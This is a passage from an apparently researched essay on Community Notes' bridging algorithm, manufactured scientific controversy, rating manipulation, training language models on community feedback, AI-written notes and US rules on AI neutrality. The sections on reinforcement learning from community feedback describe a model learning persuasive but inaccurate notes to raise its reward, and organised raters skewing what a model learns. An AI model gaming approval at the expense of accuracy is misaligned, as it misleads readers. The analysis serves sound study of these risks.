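Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0$, and subtracting them gives $f_n = 0.5$. The formula attributes all of the first camp's approval to viewpoint, so the note gets no credit for it.

Now take a note on a different post, pointing out that a photograph is ten years old. Both camps give it an average rating of 0.95. The solution is $i_n = 0.45$ and $f_n = 0$, since viewpoint explains nothing. In general, if the camps' average ratings are $a$ and $b$, then

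$$i_n = \frac{a+b}{2} - 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_n = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Bertani and colleagues, who ran X's open-source code, report that a note is rated Helpful if its $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is −0.08 or less. The note about the photograph is therefore published and the climate note isn't. To reach 0.40 in this example, a note needs an average of 0.90 across the two camps. Even if one camp gives it a 1, the other must give it at least 0.80.

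Like the voting rules in the previous section, this calculation doesn't use the evidence, so a false note would also get an $i_n$ of 0 if the second camp loved it and the first camp rejected it.

With equal camps, $i_n$ is the average rating minus a constant. This changes when one camp supplies most of the ratings. Suppose 90 people from the first camp give the climate note a 1 and 10 from the second give it a 0. The note has 90% approval, but the same two equations describe the ratings, so $i_n$ is still 0. A camp therefore can't get the notes it favours published just by submitting more ratings.

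The real algorithm adds regularisation, a penalty on values far from zero. Bertani and colleagues report a penalty weight of 0.15 for $i_u$ and $i_n$, and 0.03 for $f_u$ and $f_n$. Explaining approval by a note's helpfulness therefore carries five times the penalty of explaining it by the note's viewpoint. If only the first camp has rated a note, and everyone in it gave a 1, any values with $i_n + f_n = 0.5$ fit the ratings. The algorithm picks the pair that minimises $0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$, which is $i_n = 0.083$ and $f_n = 0.417$. With equal penalties, each would be 0.25. Approval from one camp thus raises a note's helpfulness score very little until people from the other camp approve of it too.

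The penalty also lowers the scores of notes that few people have rated. Li and Bakker explain that it stays the same size however many ratings a note has, while the influence of the ratings grows with their number. If, for illustration, the penalty pulled $i_n$ towards zero as strongly as two extra ratings would, a note that both camps rate at 0.95 would score $0.45 \times N/(N+2)$ after $N$ ratings. That is 0.34 after 6 ratings, 0.375 after 10 and 0.41 after 20, so even a note that almost everyone likes could remain hidden because too few people have rated it.

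Stewart and colleagues describe five versions of X's model, including ones that make it easier for notes to be published in places and languages with fewer volunteers, and one for a fixed list of topics. The thresholds and penalties above are for the core version.

### How many notes stay unpublished

Stewart and colleagues counted 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. About one in thirteen English notes was published, and nearly nine in ten never got a verdict.

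| Language | Notes | Helpful | Not Helpful | Needs More Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.81% | 4.13% | 88.06% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.55% | 3.23% | 85.22% |
| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.50% | 3.05% | 80.45% |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.83% | 1.53% | 92.64% |
| Serbian | 1,818 | 24.26% | 0.99% | 74.75% |

The differences between languages are not reliable evidence of differences in polarisation, because the scoring models vary and Stewart and colleagues could not see the posts the notes were about.

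The result is similar when counting posts instead of notes. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. Notes that do appear take 26 hours on average.

There is some evidence that notes on divisive subjects are less likely to win agreement across camps. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti as showing that more polarising posts seem less likely to get such a note. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not win enough agreement to be published. This is what the formula predicts for facts that divide the camps.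 Juncosa and colleagues describe simulations in which raters' bias towards their own side kept many good notes from being published.

Notes can also lack a verdict because too few people have rated them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to reach Helpful. Many of those notes may be on posts that hardly anyone saw.

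Some notes also fail because they aren't very good. Juncosa and colleagues asked 432 people to write a note on a political post and then revise it with a partner. Experts rated the joint notes 3.4 out of 10 on average and the individual notes 2.9, although some of the gain may have come from having a second try. The average improvement was 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party and only 0.16 when they did. Ratings from Democrats and Republicans showed the same pattern, so better writing could make at least some notes more acceptable to both camps.

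The absence of a published note is therefore weak evidence that the underlying fact is in doubt. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed notes on election claims are accurate, and that X publishes 26% of the accurate ones, in line with the campaign group's figure, and 2% of the inaccurate ones. Publication would then be strong evidence that a note is accurate, since about 98% of published notes would be. But about 75% of the unpublished notes would also be accurate, only slightly below the 80% for all proposed notes.

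A developer who treated a missing note as a sign that a question is open would be applying the behavioural test, which counts a question as open if the public disagrees about it. A missing note would be an even less reliable sign of disagreement than an opinion poll, because a note can also be missing if nobody wrote one or too few people rated it.

X could publish more notes by lowering the threshold, but ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) describes a "paradox of consensus", in which showing notes more often on controversial subjects might erode the trust that makes them useful. This is a serious argument for using bridging to decide which notes to display, but not to determine which are true. People who distrust official fact-checkers may accept a correction that they know their own side helped to approve.

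### How far notes depend on professional fact-checkers

Notes rarely cite professional fact-checkers directly. Stewart and colleagues found that 3.2% linked to a member of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. Of these notes, 12.7% became Helpful and 1.2% became Not Helpful, compared with 8.1% and 3.8% of other notes. In Japanese, about 12% of all notes became Helpful, compared with 25% of those citing a fact-checker. In Italian, however, notes that cited a fact-checker had slightly lower approval.

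The difference suggests that raters often respond to evidence, even though the formula doesn't take it into account. It doesn't prove that the links persuade raters, because fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, and volunteers who look for a professional source may write better notes in other ways.

Direct links probably understate how much Community Notes draws on professional fact-checking. Miller and colleagues describe research by Zhao and Naaman, who found that volunteers tend to build on professional work when addressing common misinformation topics. If so, the two systems aren't really substitutes. Meta began replacing professional fact-checking with Community Notes in the United States in 2025, and Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the network's members received no money from Meta. A platform that stops paying for checks could leave its volunteers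 with less evidence to cite.

### Whether published notes are accurate and reduce sharing

The best evidence on the accuracy of notes comes from a politically divisive subject. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. A high threshold for agreement would help explain this, since an obvious error gives at least one camp a good reason to reject a note. But the figure covers only one subject and doesn't measure how many accurate notes about vaccines stayed hidden.

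Published notes also seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds of users deleting them by 103%.

Timing limits how much notes can achieve. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving at that rate, about 95% of all reposts would have happened before a note appeared at 26 hours. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours, and on the same assumption about 82% would have happened by hour 15. A note's effect on later reposts is therefore a poor guide to how much of a false post's total audience sees the note.

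### What happened when X dropped majority voting

Before Community Notes switched to bridging at the end of February 2022, it published a note if at least 84% of raters called it helpful. The climate note with 90 votes from one camp and 10 against would have been published under that rule. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

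Bertani and colleagues found that the estimated viewpoints of contributors and notes became less sharply divided into two groups. They also built a network from contributors' ratings of each other's notes and measured how neatly it split into two opposing sides. This alignment score fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%, meaning that contributors rejected each other's notes more often, though less often along party lines.

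The division between viewpoints may have weakened because the new rule gave people less to gain from voting as a bloc, and a banner in the rating interface told them about the rule. Growth in the number of raters, from 6,155 to 12,813 before filtering, could also explain it. When Bertani and colleagues looked only at people who rated in both periods, the division still weakened, but by less. They acknowledge that other changes on the platform could have contributed and that their study can't establish the cause.

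The evidence that notes improved is much weaker. The formula's helpfulness scores didn't change significantly. Bertani and colleagues also picked 80 notes at random from each period and asked ten outside evaluators to judge each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.155). The evaluators judged helpfulness, not accuracy, and the samples included notes that neither rule would have published. The test is therefore better evidence about the notes people wrote than about which rule was better at selecting them.

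Bridging also gave a verdict on a smaller share of notes than majority voting had. Bertani and colleagues say this trades coverage for broader agreement. That may be a good trade for value questions, but when one camp rejects a settled fact, the notes left without a verdict are the ones correcting the error.

### Training a model on bridging scores

In reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a developer would use bridging scores to train a language model. Li, De and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a way to produce better notes. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

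The developer would first train a reward model on notes that volunteers have already rated, to predict how different kinds of user would rate a new one. The language model would then write several candidate notes for a post, and the reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate each candidate. The developer would put those predicted ratings through the bridging formula to estimate $i_n$ and use that estimate as the reward.

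An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, whereas RLCF would keep each camp's ratings separate until the formula combined them. It could also use ratings from a whole community instead of a small group of paid annotators.

The effect on a settled question depends on what the model writes. The previous section gave invented approval figures for answers about whether human activity is warming the climate. If they are treated as predicted ratings, the simplified formula gives these rewards:

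| Answer | People who accept the finding | People who reject it | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the finding | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gives both sides | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.225 |
| Denies the finding | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| States the finding and respectfully explains why some people doubt it | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.285 |

The tactful accurate answer scores highest. If the model never writes it, only the both-sides answer scores above the group average, so training will make the both-sides answer more common. The tactful answer would still tie with the both-sides answer if people who reject the finding rated it only 0.60. At that rating it would lose under maximum equal approval, so bridging favors accurate answers somewhat more in this example.

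Training would also remove a safeguard of Community Notes, the minimum score for publication. None of the four answers reaches 0.40, so X would publish none of them. Training that compares answers with each other has no such threshold, so it would favour the best-scoring answer even if both camps found it mediocre. A divisive fact that gets no note on X could therefore get a both-sides answer from a chatbot. This is an inference, since Li, De and colleagues proposed RLCF for writing notes, not for answering questions.

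Li, De and colleagues worry most that a model trained to raise its helpfulness score could learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. In the simplified formula, a false note that both camps would rate at 0.95 earns a reward of 0.45, more than any answer in the table. The 97% accuracy figure offers limited reassurance because it came from notes written before X let AI systems propose them, when no model was searching for wording that raised the score. The researchers add that better models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

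They also expect a simple version of RLCF to produce a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. That might make the notes more varied, but a novel note can still avoid the point the camps disagree on.

The remaining risks concern the volunteers who write and rate notes. People may stop writing notes if AI systems produce most of them, and too many notes could leave raters with too little time for each one. RLCF depends on those ratings, so hurried or careless ratings would make both the reward and the decisions about what to publish less reliable.

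### How AI-written notes have performed

X began accepting notes from AI systems in September 2025, though human raters still decide which ones appear. AI systems can take part without being trained on bridging scores, and the results so far mostly concern how raters respond to AI-written notes, not reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

Li and Bakker ran one such writer from November 2025 to January 2026, guiding it with prompts and a fixed series of steps. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note and, if so, wrote one and checked its quality. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

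Of the AI notes, 13.07% became Helpful, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score, 0.21 compared with 0.18, but the difference in how many became Helpful was too small to be reliable.

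Li and Bakker's estimates imply that the gain came mostly from raters in the centre and on the left, who scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1. Raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, and raters more often praised their sources and neutral language. That is encouraging for settled questions, where good sources exist, but Li and Bakker measured approval and did not check whether the notes were accurate.

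R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers all the AI writers. It reports that 24 active accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% became Helpful, more than double the human rate. This is compatible with Li and Bakker's lower figure for AI notes because the two studies looked at different posts. R Street compared AI and human notes on every kind of post, including many that few people saw, while Li and Bakker compared notes on posts that users had already flagged.

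The AI share then grew quickly. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, describe their own system, the Community Writer. In June 2026, it alone produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, and it used 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI systems and 30% had notes only from people. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes becoming Helpful each day rose by 86%.

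Those figures come from the people who built the system, though outsiders can check many of them using X's data. The figures measure approval, and no accuracy check comparable to the vaccine study accompanies them, even though AI systems now write a large share of what X publishes.

### Which models have learned from the ratings

The Community Writer comes closer to RLCF than Li and Bakker's system does. One of its two writing models, Grok 4.20, follows detailed written instructions. The other, CN Grok, received extra training on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Miller and colleagues don't disclose what that training rewarded. It could have been a predicted $i_n$, a note's final status or something else, so CN Grok was trained on community feedback but isn't a confirmed case of RLCF. The 52% figure covers notes from both models, so it can't show how much the extra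 training helped.

Raters' approval also shapes the Community Writer's output outside training. One component predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, and the system skips many of the others. Another, also trained on Community Notes data, rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. A third monitors incoming ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. X adds an incentive by tying the number of notes an AI writer may submit to its record. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

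These measures save volunteers' scarce time. They could also steer AI writers away from settled facts that divide the camps. A correct note on the cause of global warming might never get past the first prediction, or the system might delete it after a few hostile ratings. Miller and colleagues don't report how often this happens to accurate notes. If it is common, readers will see fewer corrections on the questions that most divide the public, even as the total number of published notes keeps rising.

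## How a settled question can be made to look disputed

If a developer labels questions contested whenever people visibly disagree about them, anyone who dislikes the accepted answer has a reason to create disagreement. While the question of what causes global warming has a reference answer, a verifier gives 0 to an answer that says experts are divided. Once the question is labeled contested, that answer can earn the highest reward, as the invented approval figures showed. A coal company can get the label changed without persuading anybody that the warming is natural, because the developer only has to accept that people disagree.

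Getting a settled claim labeled as contested can take much less persuasion than winning a majority. Suppose a developer applies the label when a third of the public rejects a claim, and 28% already reject the human cause of climate change. A campaign would need to change the minds of about 5 more people in every 100 to get the label, but more than 22 to win a majority. Disputing a claim, or rating against it, in order to change how others label or display it is called strategic contestation. Many people who dispute a claim are sincere, and a campaign can build on their doubts.

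How well this works depends on the developer's test. The behavioural test is the easiest to exploit, since a poll records disagreement whatever caused it. Under the expert consensus test, a campaign has to find dissenting experts, or people who look like experts. The Global Warming Petition Project, for example, collected more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees, most of whom did not study the climate. The epistemic test is harder to exploit because the evidence has to look uncertain, but the American tobacco industry made it look that way without faking any evidence.

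### The tobacco industry's campaign

In December 1952, Reader's Digest told a very large audience about the growing evidence that cigarettes caused cancer. The next year, doctors showed that cigarette tar produced tumours in mice. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner describe what followed in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), drawing on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed to counter the evidence with scientific research. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist. Its official purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but it mostly looked for, funded and promoted research that contradicted the growing consensus. That year it sent a pamphlet stressing results favourable to the industry to nearly 200,000 doctors,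 journalists and policymakers.

Lawsuits in the 1990s made the tobacco industry's internal documents public. Oreskes and Conway used them to show that the companies chose to make the science look disputed even though their own research had already linked smoking to health risks. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" and described it as a means of establishing a controversy.

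Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, calls a scientific controversy manufactured when someone tells the public that scientists are debating a question on which they overwhelmingly agree. Her examples include denial that HIV causes AIDS, scepticism about global warming, and intelligent design (the claim that life shows signs of a designer). People who promote such controversies are hard to answer because they often appeal to fairness and open debate. A scientist who refuses to debate them can look closed-minded, while one who accepts helps make the question look disputed.

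The documents are strong evidence of what the companies intended, but it is harder to tell how much difference the campaign made. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave money to politicians. Governments might have acted slowly even without the campaign.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to separate the effect of the campaign from these other causes. Scientists in the simulation compare two options. Option A works 50% of the time. Option B works slightly more often, 55% of the time in one version, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Those who think B is probably better keep testing it and share their results.

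Policymakers read results from some of the scientists but run no tests themselves. At the start they doubt B, giving it on average a 25% chance of being the better option. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policymakers only those that favour A, without inventing or altering any. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

The policymakers update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. If they see $s$ successes and $f$ failures of option B, then

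$$\text{new odds that B is better} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{s-f}$$

A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose scientists publish ten studies of ten trials each, with 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 successes. That makes 55 successes in 100 trials, exactly the rate B should produce. What a policymaker concludes depends on which studies arrive:

| What the policymaker reads | Belief that B is better |
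|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% |
| All ten studies | 71% |
| Five of the studies, with 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 successes | 43% |
| The same five, plus the three least favourable studies from the propagandist | 13% |

Every study in the last row is real and the policymaker calculates correctly, but the policymaker still ends up further from the truth than at the start. One of the forwarded studies was already among the first five, so the policymaker counts it twice. Without the repeat, the belief would be 18%, still below the starting point. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that removing double counting made the propagandist less effective but didn't change the overall pattern.

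In many of their simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they consulted more of the scientists or if the difference between the options was larger. Larger studies also helped because fewer of them favour the worse option by chance, and when the studies were large enough, the propagandist had almost none to forward. If B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will favour A, compared with 13% of hundred-trial studies and fewer than 0.1% of thousand-trial studies.

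More research didn't always help. If policymakers kept listening to the same number of scientists while the field grew, the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate could also make things worse. Earlier work with similar models had found that slow agreement often protects scientists from settling on a wrong theory too soon, but when the propagandist has more influence on policymakers than the scientists do, each extra round moves the policymakers further from the truth.

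The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the results that favour A. This works best with tiny studies. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials of B could run them as 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the roughly 450 failures, so that B seems never to work. A single study with all 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

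An honest journalist can have a similar effect. In another version, the policymakers got all their information from a journalist who shared one result for each side in every round, and this made them slower to accept the truth. From 1949 to 1987, the American Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its preferred research on air.

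The simulation shows that selective sharing can mislead careful readers, but it probably overstates the danger for readers who know who chose the studies. The simulated policymakers treat forwarded results like any others, while a real official might discount a study that came from a tobacco company. Someone deciding whether to label a question contested may not know who chose the studies. A reviewer or language model that reads only the first results of a web search can't easily tell how many studies exist or why these ones are easy to find. The risk would be greatest in fields like medicine and nutrition, where people vary and many small studies have conflicting results.

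### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

People can also make a claim look disputed by rating against it. Community Notes is vulnerable to this because a note needs approval from both camps, so either camp can block it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how much damage dishonest raters could do. They ran X's code on invented notes and raters, so they could set in advance how helpful each note was. They measured suppression, the share of helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish, and pollution, the share of published notes that were not helpful.

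The algorithm worked well when everyone was honest and all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, with suppression at 1.3% and pollution at 7%. Real volunteers rate only a tiny fraction of the available notes, so the main simulations had 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, under 1% of the possible total. Truong and colleagues report suppression consistently above 40% in these simulations, although elsewhere they give 30–40% for the most favourable case. Sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference, since the larger simulations also assumed that notes varied more in quality.

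All the raters in those tests were honest. Suppression still rose above 80% when they differed greatly in how generous they were, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were highly polarised. Honest raters can therefore leave many good notes unpublished.

Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who deliberately give low ratings to notes they recognise as helpful:

| Bad raters | What happened |
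|---|---|
| About 12% of all raters, each acting alone against any helpful note | The algorithm published no helpful notes |
| About 20%, acting only against helpful notes that lean to one side | It published none of the targeted notes, and the others were unaffected |
| 5–19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes they rated | It suppressed 90% of the targeted notes |

The filter that removes raters who regularly disagree with the consensus caught most of the independent bad raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they influenced the verdicts so much that their ratings no longer looked unusual.

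A real campaign might need far fewer people than these percentages imply. On a system with 1.3 million raters, 5% would be 65,000 people, which seems more than most campaigns could recruit. But the simulated bad raters came across notes largely at random, whereas organisers can send their members to a single note, as the Telegram channel mentioned earlier did. If a note has only twenty ratings, a few dozen people could be enough.

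The simulation also defines "helpful" by the algorithm's own standard, which rules out notes that appeal strongly to one side. A correct climate note that one side hates might not count as helpful, so the suppression rate wouldn't include its loss. Manipulation would add to the losses that the bridging formula already causes for settled facts that divide the public.

### What real raters have done

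In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs used real ratings to follow 43,782 published notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. They found that 13,202 of them, or 30.2%, later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, while notes on science and the economy were less likely to.

Publishing a note brought in new raters. In the four hours after a note appeared, the immediate jump in ratings was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for those that stayed. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to sort raters into those who usually agreed with the note's writer, those who usually disagreed and everyone else. After publication, the first group became more supportive and the second more hostile, and both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared.

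People who usually disagreed with the writer supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around publication. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without these raters, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. They also found that these raters turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which fits that explanation. But removing a note's critics tends to raise its score whether or not their criticism is fair, so the rerun can't show that the notes deserved to stay up.

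It is even harder to tell whether anyone organised the hostile ratings. Chuai and colleagues say their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. People who sincerely dislike a note can leave the same ratings as people who were told to reject it. Evidence of coordination has to come from elsewhere, such as messages telling people how to rate the note.

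A few very active volunteers also have a lot of influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings. When they removed the ten most active raters and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed.

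Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the rest, with more of them tending to defend Republican accounts. They estimated this from the ratings themselves. Someone who rejects a note criticising a Republican's post, for example, counts as leaning Republican. Raters with good judgment could therefore look partisan if the notes on one party's posts were better than those on the other's.

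Nothing in the study suggests that the hyperactive raters coordinated or cheated. Thousands of notes disappeared in the rerun without their ratings, so those ratings had helped the notes appear. Fewer notes might vanish in practice, because X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, while the rerun let old notes change status. Even so, a campaign that could recruit some of the most active volunteers would not have to win over the average one.

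### Raters who misreport their preferences

A developer who trains a model on people's ratings faces the same problem, since a rater can misreport an opinion to influence what the model learns. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule uses rankings to choose among at least three possible winners, and no single voter always decides the result, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Some rules are much easier to exploit than others, though.

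Average approval is an easy target because raters can exaggerate. In the earlier invented example, people who accept the finding on global warming gave the plain answer 0.90 and the both-sides answer 0.75, and the both-sides answer took the lead once about 23% of raters rejected the finding. Now suppose that those who reject it give the plain answer 0 and the both-sides answer 1. If their share is $q$, the averages are

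$$\text{plain: } 0.90(1-q) \qquad \text{both sides: } 0.75(1-q) + q$$

They are equal when $q = 0.15/1.15$, or about 13%. By exaggerating, a much smaller group can get the both-sides answer rewarded. Exaggeration works less well if people who accept the finding also exaggerate, giving the plain answer 1 and the both-sides answer 0. The threshold then rises to 50%, the same as in a majority vote.

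Raters have less opportunity to do this when they choose between two answers, because no vote can count for more than one. They can still misrepresent how they rank several answers, which could change what an ordinary reward model learns, as described in the section on preference judgments.

Reinforcement learning from community feedback would reward approval from both camps, which would give organised raters in a small camp more power. In the earlier example, the tactful accurate answer scored highest, partly because people who reject the finding gave it an average of 0.72. If a campaign persuaded just over one in six of them to give it 0 instead, their average would fall below 0.60 and the both-sides answer would take the lead. If the group makes up 30% of all raters, the campaign would need only about 5% of the total. This calculation uses the simplified bridging formula and ignores the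 filter that might catch some of these raters.

Paid annotators have less opportunity to organise. They usually judge prompts a contractor assigns, may not know which developer will use their work, and can lose the job if their answers look careless. A system that takes ratings from public volunteers is more exposed to organised campaigns because people can join for political reasons and choose what to rate. Published rules make such a system easier to check, but they also let a campaign work out which ratings will have the most effect.

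### American rules on truth and neutrality in AI

A government can pressure developers directly, without going through evidence or ratings. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. In late September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued its own contract clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon followed with contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

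| Document | On truth | On neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" and be truthful when users want facts | Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same wording | The same wording without "such as DEI" |
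| GSA clause, September 2026 | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty | No ban on building in ideological judgments, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | Apply the order's principle | Apply the order's principle |

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The order also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

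Read literally, the order's wording on truth works against false balance. It ties uncertainty to the state of reliable information, which is close to the epistemic test, and doesn't mention public disagreement. A model that plainly stated that human activity is the cause of global warming would comply. But someone has to decide which information is reliable, and the order doesn't specify who or how.

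The wording on neutrality is riskier for factual questions because it doesn't clearly separate ideology from fact. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts that it says can distort AI. Both terms carry political meaning, but they also overlap with questions that research can answer, such as whether employers respond differently to job applications that are identical except for the name. A cautious developer might treat such a question as contested even when the evidence is good. This is an inference about incentives, and none of these documents describes a developer doing so.

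The rules give developers some protection. They apply to what the government buys, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. It also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer that published which questions it labels as contested, and why, might therefore have a good defence, even if officials disliked some of the labels.

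OMB requires agencies to collect only basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model. Agencies can also ask about training that affects a model's factual accuracy, instructions for handling contradictory information, and the results of political bias tests. These optional questions seem to cover training labels that mark a factual question as contested. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in March for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If she is right, the rules may put less pressure on developers than their wording suggests.

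### How the rules stood in late 2026

The GSA softened its rules after companies complained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency removed most uses of that phrase from the September clause. It issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulations, effective 19 October, and the clause stays in force until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

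The government kept considerable power, however. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that it may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and that it can suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the company fixed the problem. Contractors also have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's answers much more biased or less truthful. According to Will, some commenters on the drafts welcomed the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. Their worry is reasonable, because an official could apply the term "unsolicited ideological content" to a correct answer that one party dislikes.

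The Pentagon's memo of 20 October kept both of the order's principles and called compliance mandatory, though Harper notes that Pentagon departments may adapt the contract language to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an answer that may break the rules. In November, Lyskawa (2026) warned in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller companies from bidding.

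A complaints process can catch errors, and companies can answer complaints with evidence. But complaining usually takes less work than answering. If a plain answer about vaccines brings regular complaints and a both-sides answer brings none, a company may choose the second even if it would win every dispute. Under the order's wording on truth, someone could also complain about the both-sides answer. Whether the rules encourage false balance will depend largely on which kind of complaint officials take seriously.

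The pressure may also be temporary, because the budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless its director extends it. The lapse would not cancel the order, however.

### The case that pressure corrects real bias

The best argument for political pressure is that developers make biased choices and have little reason to fix them until someone complains. The executive order gives three examples. One model generated images that changed the race or sex of popes, American founders and Vikings. Another rejected requests for pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but fulfilled similar requests about other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

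The first example is a factual error that anyone can check. It matches the behaviour of Google's Gemini, and public criticism led Google to stop the model from generating images of people in February 2024, well before the order. The second is a plain inconsistency. The third is a poor answer to a far-fetched moral question and is weak evidence of how models handle facts. The order covers language models, so its two image examples fit it loosely, although the budget office tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools where feasible.

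Stray and colleagues' PARETO study gives the complaint some further support. On questions of policy and values, the more liberal side approved of the default answers from four of the five models more than the more conservative side did, and a conservative official could reasonably ask why. But uneven approval is much weaker evidence of bias on a factual question, where one side may be wrong.

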